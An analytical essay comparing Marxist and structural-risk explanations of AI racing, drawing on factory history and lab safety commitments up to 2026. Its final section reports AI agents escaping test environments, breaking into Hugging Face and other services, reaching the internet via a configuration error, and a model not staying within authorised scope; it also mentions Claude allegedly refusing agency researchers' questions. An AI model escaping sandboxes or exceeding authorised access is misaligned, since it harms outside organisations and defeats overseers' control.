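Technology can also make conflict more likely. Before the First World War, Europe's railway timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one much-debated interpretation, this helped to turn a crisis into a general war, although the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry that AI could have a similar effect by helping states to find one another's nuclear submarines. A government that expected to lose its submarines might strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system malfunctioned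 and nobody misused one. They also ask whether AI makes competition look more like a contest with a single winner, a view that several frontier labs now hold.

The categories overlap, since structural causes contributed to an accident at Uber. One could reserve the term "structural risk" for cases in which such causes matter most, but *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that the category would then have vague boundaries. Calling a risk "structural" also affects who gets the blame. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggested to him that no particular person or organisation was at fault. That would excuse Uber's engineers too easily, because they chose to switch off the brake,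 even though they were under pressure.

### Dafoe's theory of selection

Allan Dafoe had already proposed a more general theory, which he called military-economic adaptationism. He wanted to defend part of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and that societies have to adapt to it. Scholars often use "technological determinism" only as a criticism, because when they study an invention closely they find people bargaining and making choices. Dafoe thought both sides could be right, depending mainly on the scale at which they looked.

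Japan illustrates this. In the 1630s its rulers banned their subjects from travelling abroad and confined foreign trade to a few places. For about two centuries Japan managed without the kind of navy that Western states were building. American warships arrived in 1853 to demand access, and within a few decades a new Japanese government was buying modern ships and building factories. Japan's rulers could choose their technology freely in 1750, but between 1700 and 1900 the world's great navies converged on much the same ships.

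In Dafoe's theory, economic and military competition makes groups converge on competitive methods. Rivals defeat or ruin some of the groups that choose uncompetitive methods, and other groups copy what works. Under this theory, individuals have a lot of freedom in the short term and much less in the long term. Applied to AI, it suggests that a lab's leaders can decide when to release a model but have little influence over whether somebody eventually builds one like it.

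Dafoe's account is the closest non-Marxist theory to competitive accumulation. Like Cliff and Harman, he treats markets and wars as two sources of the same kind of pressure, but he does not need a theory of profit or class. The rivalry between Rome and Carthage, which Harman deliberately excluded, would easily fit Dafoe's account.

Dafoe and Marx would also disagree about how private ownership relates to competition. For Marx, firms compete as they do because private owners produce for sale. On Dafoe's theory, competition between societies could itself select for private ownership, if countries with private firms grow richer and better armed than countries without them. This competition would then supply the selection mechanism that was missing from Cohen's reading of Marx.

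The military half of the theory has some support. States get most of their technology from abroad, and Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that they adopt it faster when they compete more with other states, because their leaders want to avoid attack or coercion. This argument concerns the adoption of existing technology, so it does not show that competition makes states careless in developing new technology. Selection favours whatever helps a group to win, which sometimes includes care. To apply Dafoe's theory to reckless AI development, one has to assume that haste brings an advantage before it causes an accident.

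### Companies and armies in a race

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside distinguish AI races from malicious use, accidents inside organisations and AI systems that escape human control. They think failing to stop the races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could not recover.

The best evidence about companies in these accounts is an internal email from Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive. He wrote that holding back over problems the company could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error". Schillace was writing to colleagues, so he had less reason to exaggerate the pressure than an executive addressing regulators. The email does not show which checks, if any, Microsoft skipped.

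Hendrycks and colleagues also describe disasters in other industries. In the 1960s Ford was losing American customers to imported cars, and it planned to develop the Pinto in only 25 months. It put the petrol tank near the rear bumper, where a collision could make it explode. In Bhopal, India, a subsidiary of the chemical company Union Carbide neglected maintenance and training as its profits fell, and in 1984 a gas leak from its plant killed thousands of people. The subsidiary behaved like the factory owner in Marx's example who can't match his rival's costs and has to save money elsewhere.

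These cases are all disasters, so they can't show how often competing firms take proper care. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss disasters that happened with little competition, and conclude that organisations need a strong safety culture even without rivals. Comparing accident rates in more and less competitive industries would give better evidence, but they don't attempt this.

Some structural-risk accounts go beyond Dafoe by applying natural selection to the AI systems themselves. Selection requires variants that differ from one another, pass on their features and spread at different rates. AI models meet these conditions because developers build on their most successful models and rivals imitate them. The models that spread may be those best at replacing workers or hardest for users to switch off, even if nobody designed them to be.

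This argument works better for models than for labs, because selection needs many trials. Four companies released dozens of models in 2026 alone, but there have been only a handful of frontier labs. Hendrycks and colleagues go too far when they write that the values of safety-minded staff at OpenAI and Anthropic "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures", because Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022 and later became one of the leading labs.

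Their argument about armies relies on comparing risks. A country's leaders might believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while refraining means a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Suppose a leader scores victory at 100, defeat at 50 and a loss of control, which might kill everyone, at 0, and that the new weapons would give an even chance of victory if they stayed under control. Refraining then has an expected score of 50.5, and building the weapons 67.5. The leader would do better to refrain only if defeat scored more than about 81. If both sides build the weapons and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control rises to 19 per cent.

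The leader in this example doesn't own anything or make a profit. The result depends on how bad defeat seems and on the belief that the enemy will win otherwise. It could change if reliable information about the enemy's plans were easy to get, or if the enemy were less frightening.

### Handing over control

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how competition could lead to catastrophe even if no AI system ever attacked anyone. It is mostly about the organisations that use AI, not the labs that build it. It argues that companies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people as workers, customers and taxpayers. In the United States, wages and other payments for work make up about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending is equal to about 70 per cent.

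A company whose staff check every decision will be slower than one that lets AI decide, and may lose business as a result. The law adds to its disadvantage, since employers have to pay social security contributions and follow minimum-wage and safety rules for people but not for AI. Employers and workers also have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes people even less competitive. Anyone who resists these pressures eventually loses out.

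Much of *Gradual Disempowerment* resembles Marxist writing about automation, but it differs on the role of owners. Marx described the capitalist as a wheel in a machine, but one who still grew rich from it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI systems may take over decisions about investment and hiring, and some might effectively own themselves. Profits could then be reinvested with no capitalist in charge. The argument assumes that human checks are mainly a cost. But a bank that loses money through its AI's mistakes has a reason to pay for human checks, at least until the AI makes fewer mistakes than the people checking it.

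Competition could also weaken the rules that might restrain it. Companies that profit from replacing people could use some of their profits to influence politicians and public opinion, which would help them replace more people. A government that got most of its tax revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

### Rules at home and abroad

Zwetsloot and Dafoe think governments can relieve competitive pressure more easily within a country than between countries. Legislatures and courts can impose rules that each firm knows its rivals must also follow. When this fails, they say, it is usually because regulators lack money or expertise. Countries have no such authority above them. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, knew well that autonomous weapons could cause accidents, but said that the United States might adopt them if its adversaries did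 and it found itself at a disadvantage.

Rendall and colleagues agree that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a state, but that this is hard to do beyond its borders. They also show how international rivalry can block domestic regulation. Opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. So a government that could slow all of its own labs may choose not to.

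Agreement among most developers might not be enough either, because the least cautious one could decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 study found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could afford to build a frontier model in 2026, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

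Structural-risk accounts give more reason for hope about sharing safety research. No state wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligent AI, so each has a reason to share methods that would prevent it. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. States can cooperate in this way without trusting each other or slowing down.

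### Private ownership or the lack of a common authority

Structural-risk writers trace the race to competition between rivals whom no common authority can bind, while Marxists usually trace it to private ownership and production for profit. Publicly owned labs that still have rivals should race much as private labs do on the structural account, but much less on the Marxist one. Putting all private labs under one strict law should be enough to stop the race on the structural account, but not on the Marxist one.

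The Soviet arms programme is hard to explain if races need private owners. The Soviet state owned its arms factories, yet it competed with the United States in nuclear weapons for four decades, and each side saw the other's arsenal as a threat to its survival. Cliff argued that military rivalry had made the Soviet Union capitalist. This keeps capitalism in the explanation only by conceding that rivalry can have the same effect as private ownership. Marxists who reject Cliff's argument, as Mandel did, need another explanation for the arms race.

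Soviet biological weapons are a harder case for both sides. In April 1979 a military research facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the leak to a procedural failure and poor maintenance, and say the facility faced no significant competitive pressure. Yet the facility existed because of rivalry with the West. The Soviet programme nevertheless grew after the United States gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969, and by the time of the leak both countries had joined a treaty that banned them.

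Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating, or the programme's managers may have wanted to protect their own positions. Private profit cannot explain either motive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that an agreement needs ways to detect and punish violations. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, so on their account it was always likely to fail.

Other agreements have done better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The missile treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew. Private companies made many of the banned chemicals, and some later sold substitutes at a profit. Neither agreement required a world government or an end to private ownership, although the availability of substitutes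 must have helped the Montreal Protocol. A lab that gives up a more powerful model may have nothing comparable to sell instead.

We have little direct evidence about publicly owned AI labs, because private companies have built most of the leading models, but other public projects give some idea of what to expect. The space shuttle Challenger exploded soon after NASA launched it in January 1986, when the space race had largely faded. Three months later, a badly prepared night shift at Chernobyl, a Soviet state power station, lost control of a reactor during a safety test. Neither public ownership nor a lack of rivals guaranteed care, so critics of private labs can't assume that a public one would be safe.

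A publicly owned project can also race. In 2024 a commission that advises the American Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that countries might instead develop advanced AI together, as they do particle physics at CERN. Both projects would free researchers from pressure to please investors, but only the joint one would remove a rival. This is good evidence for the structural account, at least logically, because a national lab would have the same reason to hurry under public ownership as under private ownership.

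Aircraft makers are private companies under strict regulation, but Boeing still rushed out a more fuel-efficient airliner, the 737 MAX, to compete with Airbus. It did too little testing and pilot training, and the American regulator let Boeing's own employees do part of the certification. Two crashes months apart killed 346 people, and regulators around the world then grounded the plane for more than a year.

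Marxists can explain why rules get weakened better than a writer who notes only that a regulator existed. A company whose owners gain from weaker rules always has a reason to weaken them, and often the money to do it. Rendall and colleagues describe something similar in AI, where much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry. But fatal crashes of large airliners are rare, and strict rules have made flying much safer even though private companies still make the planes and compete to sell them. The Factory Acts likewise shortened the working day in mills that stayed in private hands.

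Competition without a binding rule explains racing between rivals better than private ownership does, because states race too and regulation can make private firms take care. Private ownership helps explain who resists the rules and why they keep resisting after a law passes. It isn't the full explanation, because the Soviet state evaded a treaty although it had no private owners.

The table compares both accounts with the game-theoretic one.

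| | Marxist | Game-theoretic | Structural-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Firms and, on some accounts, states, through the people who run them | Players with choices and payoffs, usually whole labs or states | Engineers, executives, officers and officials who respond to their situation |
| Where the pressure comes from | Production for profit, which competition enforces on each firm | The payoffs, which the modeller usually takes as given | Competition with no authority over all the rivals, which new technology can intensify |
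| Role of belief | Usually secondary, because losses punish a firm whatever its owner believes | Decisive in a stag hunt, but not in a single prisoner's dilemma | Important, because fear or a false story about a rival can start a race |
| What it predicts | New executives change little, and firms go on resisting limits | Restraint can last if rivals trust one another, or can see one another's conduct and expect to meet again | Rivals race whoever owns them, and restraint is harder between states than within one |
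| Suggested remedy | Public control of investment, with laws as partial relief | Different payoffs, better monitoring and repeated dealings | Regulation at home, verified agreements abroad, shared safety research and perhaps a joint public project |

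## Voluntary safety commitments

Between 2023 and 2026, frontier labs made safety promises that no law enforced. The Marxist argument implies that a promise is more likely to last if a lab can keep it without falling behind its rivals. Suppose a lab is five months ahead of its nearest rival and has promised to spend three months making each new model safer before releasing it. It can keep that promise and still release first. If the rival closes the gap to two months, the same promise puts the lab a month behind, and its leaders will want to change it. A rule that made both labs wait three months would preserve the two-month lead.

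A lab under this pressure can be expected to make promises that put it at a disadvantage conditional on what rivals do, weaken them as rivals catch up, and ask for a law that binds everyone. A rival may well oppose the law, because it does best if the other lab waits and it doesn't. The argument therefore predicts calls for a law mainly from firms whose restraint already puts them at a disadvantage. It predicts nothing about promises that carry no such disadvantage, which a lab can keep in any market.

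### The potters' petition

Twenty-six firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, England, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, petitioned early in 1863 for "some legislative enactment" on working hours, especially children's. They said they deplored the evils of the trade but could not prevent them by "any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". Marx cites the petition in a footnote to chapter 10 of *Capital* to support his claim that competition overrides an owner's good will.

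The petition is stronger evidence than an executive's complaint about competition, because the potters asked Parliament for a limit on working hours that would bind them too. An owner who only wanted an excuse for long hours had no reason to do that. Still, large firms can often meet a new rule more easily than small ones, so Wedgwood may have hoped to gain on its smaller rivals. After the petition appeared in the first report of an official commission on child labour, Parliament extended factory law to the makers of earthenware.

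In the same footnote, Marx describes how the mill owners of Blackburn did agree to shorten working hours for a fixed period, after cotton became expensive around 1871. The wealthier ones, who both spun and wove, used the fall in output to expand their own businesses at the expense of the small owners. The small owners then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised to contribute money. So a voluntary agreement can run its full term and still move business from weaker firms to stronger ones.

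### The Factory Acts

An unenforced law works much like a voluntary promise. Parliament passed five laws on factory labour between 1802 and 1833 but, in Marx's words, was shrewd enough "not to vote a penny for their carrying out". Owners continued to make children work all night when it suited them.

Britain's Factory Act of 1833, which was enforced by inspectors, limited children under 13 in cotton, wool, flax and silk mills to eight hours of work a day and teenagers under 18 to twelve. But owners could spread those hours over a 15-hour day, with breaks whenever they liked, so an inspector who found a child at work in the evening couldn't tell how long the child had worked. By 1844 some owners who had obeyed the Act were petitioning Parliament about the "immoral competition of their false brethren". These owners were already paying for restraint, which makes them the clearest case of what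 we would expect from the competitive accumulation argument. The Factory Act of 1844 counted every child's hours from the moment the first child started work, as measured by a public clock.

Many other owners fought the law. Before a ten-hour limit for women and teenagers took effect in 1848, they cut wages and collected petitions against it from workers, some of whom signed for fear of dismissal. Afterwards they defied the inspectors. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, brought ten prosecutions, and the magistrates supported him in one. In Stockport, a mill owner named Eskrigge devised a scheme for evading the limit, but an inspector rejected it. Eskrigge then sat as one of four magistrates at the trial of another owner who had introduced the same scheme. The magistrates acquitted the owner, and Eskrigge adopted the scheme in his own mill.

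Parliament settled the matter in 1850 with a compromise. It raised the limit to ten and a half hours but allowed women and teenagers to work only between six in the morning and six in the evening, which anyone with a clock could check.

Owners' petitions played a small part in bringing about these laws. Factory workers had made the ten-hour day their main economic demand, and Tory politicians who disliked the manufacturers helped them. When Horner's inspectors questioned 10,270 men in 181 mills, about 70 per cent wanted a ten-hour day. Competition constrained the men working overtime much as it did their employers. Most said they would rather work ten hours for less pay, but that others would take their places if they refused.

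### From unconditional to conditional promises

The labs' early promises were mostly about testing. Eight companies promised in September 2023 to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the same two months earlier. Testing takes some time, but a lab can still release a model whatever the results.

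In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. The promise could be expensive to keep, and it did not depend on what competitors did. But each company set its own limits, so it could choose ones it was unlikely to reach.

Anthropic already had such a policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, and the safeguards required at each level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the company's commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

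The company kept the part of this promise that took effect. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards for its most capable models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says it did this alone and at a reasonable cost. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a few months of its first one, and calls this a "race to the top". Competition can evidently lead companies to adopt safety measures when they can afford them.

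In October 2024 Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it would first confirm that the danger had changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

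On 24 February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the general pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other labs from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. An appendix sets out what it will do in three situations involving competitors. The last row of the table gives a situation the appendix leaves out.

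| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case of this kind | Match or exceed their safeguards | Yes, until it has done so |
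| One competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Competitors are close, and at least one has weak safeguards | Keep to its own published plans | No promise to delay |

"Highly capable" means that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The first row resembles the lab with a five-month lead, which can use some of that lead for safety. The second is the stag hunt, in which restraint benefits a lab if everyone else shows it. In the fourth row, Anthropic's own document closely matches the theory. It promises no delay in the position where, according to Marx's argument, competition keeps a firm from holding back.

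Anthropic added some promises that hold whatever its rivals do. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts will review it in some cases. If the company decides to go ahead mainly because other labs' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Keeping these promises takes staff time and may embarrass the company, but it doesn't require Anthropic to wait while a competitor moves ahead.

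### Competition and other explanations

Anthropic blames a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly but the result is bad for all. It says that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is an argument that pausing alone would do no good, not that it would ruin Anthropic. But the company adds that responsible developers would then lose their ability to do safety research, which is a claim about what happens to a lab that falls behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

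Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a member of Anthropic's board contrasted the new policy with tying the company to the mast. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. A pledge to pause is similarly useful because it binds a lab when breaking the pledge becomes attractive. Anthropic removed this constraint before that happened.

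The timing of Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge fits poorly with the prediction that promises weaken as rivals catch up. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and two months later it overtook OpenAI in business customers, so it was gaining ground when it dropped the pledge. A Marxist can reasonably answer that sensible executives respond to a penalty before they suffer it. But this makes the prediction much harder to test, because almost any weakened promise could then count as a response to future competition.

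Anthropic's announcement also gives reasons that have little to do with rivals. One is that its capability levels turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish. Nobody has an instrument comparable to the factory inspector's clock for telling whether a model has become dangerous.

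Poor drafting also contributed. Anthropic had left the safeguards for its highest levels largely undefined in 2023, and by 2026 it considered fixed lists of controls too rigid. In October 2024 it had already lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, for practical reasons.

Some of the safeguards may also have been unachievable. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, according to which security against hackers working for the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. A lab without competitors would face the same obstacle, but it could wait for that help without losing anything to a rival. The old pledge might therefore have led to a long pause, which Anthropic didn't want to risk because it had competitors.

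The ambiguity of the tests explains why Anthropic rewrote the levels, but it doesn't explain the appendix on competitors. Anthropic's delays now depend on what rivals do, and only a reason about rivals explains that. If unclear evidence had been the whole problem, Anthropic could have kept its pledge and stopped whenever it was in doubt, just as it says it had been introducing the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, and the contents page of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, still lists the appendix.

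Politics is harder to separate from competition. Anthropic says that the political climate had turned against regulation and that federal action on safety had barely begun. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, responds in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that AI companies had stalled regulation for years. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he says. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. If he is right, a lab that cites the lack of a law as its reason for dropping a promise may be partly responsible for that lack. However, he doesn't distinguish between labs that lobbied against rules and labs that supported them.

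Labs can weaken their promises without becoming less restrained. They paused several times in the summer and autumn of 2026 after incidents and warnings.

### The price of refusing the Pentagon

A few days after Anthropic weakened its policy, it kept a different promise to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the American Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, and the negotiations failed.

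On 3 March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which barred Claude from the department's contracts, including work that other companies do for it. Anthropic sued. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that in August a Californian court found one of the declarations unlawful, partly because the government was punishing the company for speaking out. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

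The appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion without needing to find that the company meant any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and feared that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority thought this fear reasonable. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority also concluded that the exclusion resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. On that finding, Anthropic could have kept the business by giving up the promise.

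Anthropic's refusal is the best counter-example to the view that labs abandon any promise that costs them money. Its strength as a counter-example depends on how much the refusal cost. Even if all the revenue from the contract had come in the first half of 2026, it would have added little more than 1 per cent to Anthropic's revenue for that period. The ban on contractors' using Claude for Pentagon work may have cost more, and Anthropic couldn't know in advance how far the government would go. But the refusal also brought in customers. Axios reported that Claude's app topped Apple's download charts in the following days.

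The refusal also differed from the restraint that the argument mainly concerns, because Anthropic turned down one buyer and two uses but could keep improving its models as fast as before. A promise to delay a model would have affected every customer. The argument implies that a growing firm can refuse a customer more easily than it can pause development, and Anthropic's two decisions, made a few days apart, are consistent with that.

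A named official, rather than a competitor, ordered the penalty, and the company could take him to court. This was therefore not the "mute compulsion" of economic relations that Marx described.

OpenAI's response is better evidence for the Marxist side. Hours after the department cut off Claude, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. It said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics argued that its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. The government soon had another supplier, much as a shop in 1863 could buy cheap plates from another potter if one firm sent its child workers home early. If OpenAI did accept uses that Anthropic had refused, Anthropic's promise only changed which company supplied the military.

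That shows that a single lab's refusal achieves little, but not that OpenAI was compelled to act. Nothing suggests that OpenAI would have lost existing business by declining. Like the first of the two bakery owners, it seems to have responded to an opportunity rather than a threat.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement with Donald Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, partly to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor will each check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors will oversee both. Trump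 called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

Rivals signed this promise together, so no lab can object that it would be holding back alone. The promise also constrains them little, because none of the four layers obliges a company to delay or withhold a model. The companies have accepted more inspection but much less restraint than in the promise made in Seoul two years earlier. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

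Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. Each company can choose an auditor and a standard that suit it. This is less blatant than Eskrigge's seat on the Stockport bench, because the auditors are outsiders, but competitors still can't tell whether two favourable audits are equivalent. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually solve the problem.

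The accord has already had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI gave four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its unreleased models, training data and staff, and said this supported its commitments under the accord. OpenAI also had legal reasons to invite inspectors in, because California was suing it at the time. The state's attorney general counted 80 incidents of "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

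On 3 December the administration met the companies and set deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. A fair test of the accord will come when an auditor finds a fault that would take months to fix while a competitor is about to release a model.

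Voluntary promises can also acquire legal force without a new law. The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that commitments like these can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. If courts adopted that standard, a lab that skipped an audit might find it harder to defend itself after an accident, and careful labs would be at less of a disadvantage.

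### Who asks for a law

Anthropic has asked for a law in terms similar to the potters'. It says in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems, and whether their arguments are good enough. It wants countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

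Other parts of the industry have pushed the opposite way. In May 2026 the Trump administration drafted an order that would have given the government 90 days to examine powerful models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant who says Trump delayed the order after pushback from industry, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had advised him on AI. The version he signed allows 30 days. According to EY's *Executive Action Alert*, White House officials had also objected to the earlier draft. Sacks's opposition shows that the people with money in AI disagree about rules, as the mill owners did, but it doesn't show that the labs wanted a weaker order, because he doesn't run a frontier lab.

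The prediction that firms will ask for a law holds only for some of them, and Marx's history suggests these are the firms at a disadvantage against less restrained competitors. The owners who complained in 1844 had been obeying the rules while others cheated, and the small owners of Blackburn had been losing business. Anthropic fits that description better than most labs because it had the strictest published policy, and a law requiring others to match it would cost Anthropic less than it would cost them. Its request for a law is consistent with real concern about safety, but also with a wish to raise competitors' costs.

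A national law does not bind foreign rivals, and opponents of factory regulation used that argument too. Mill owners who evaded the ten-hour limit said their practice was the only way to preserve "the industrial supremacy of Great Britain". Yet the regulated industries grew rapidly between 1853 and 1860, although Prussian factory hands worked at least ten hours a week longer than English ones. Marx says the owners who had resisted the law then boasted of the contrast with trades still unregulated. English mills had advantages in machinery and experience that foreign competitors could not quickly copy, whereas DeepSeek has shown that a Chinese lab can catch up fast. An American lab might therefore lose more under a national law than a Lancashire mill did, but the mill owners' warnings are a reason to ask for evidence of how much.

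## Pauses by one lab, by the industry and by law

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026 and shelved a model. Anthropic held one model back for about four months and postponed training another. No law required any of this, so the pauses look like evidence against the claim that competition leaves a lab no choice.

### What stopped, and for how long

The agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says it immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on work that let them execute code. On 18 August it announced that it had also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts at a task. Campus Technology's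 *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Smaller training runs continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra*, and within a week the company was releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used and restarted on 1 October. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October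 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic's longest delay came earlier in the year, when it kept its Claude Mythos model from the general public between February and June. In April it gave about 40 organisations access to a preview, because the model could find thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. In August, after disclosing that its models had broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training.

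On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that he attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and security, not to any incident. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to protecting and monitoring them, and more than 100 other employees are following. Continued smaller-scale research will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei says he will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

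| Lab and start of pause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | General release of Claude Mythos | About four months |
| OpenAI, July | Some internal use of frontier models, then some reinforcement learning | Two weeks for most of the training, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
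| OpenAI, September | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next flagship | At least six weeks |

Outsiders can't check most of these dates. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pre-training starts. But Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The newsletter's author therefore believes that Anthropic did delay something.

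### Do the pauses refute the argument?

A Marxist can reply that the pauses were brief or partial, or that they served the company. OpenAI's fit that description well. A company whose agents break into other businesses can expect lawsuits and frightened customers, so it has commercial reasons to stop and repair the fault. OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delays were real, but going without the standards might have cost the company more.

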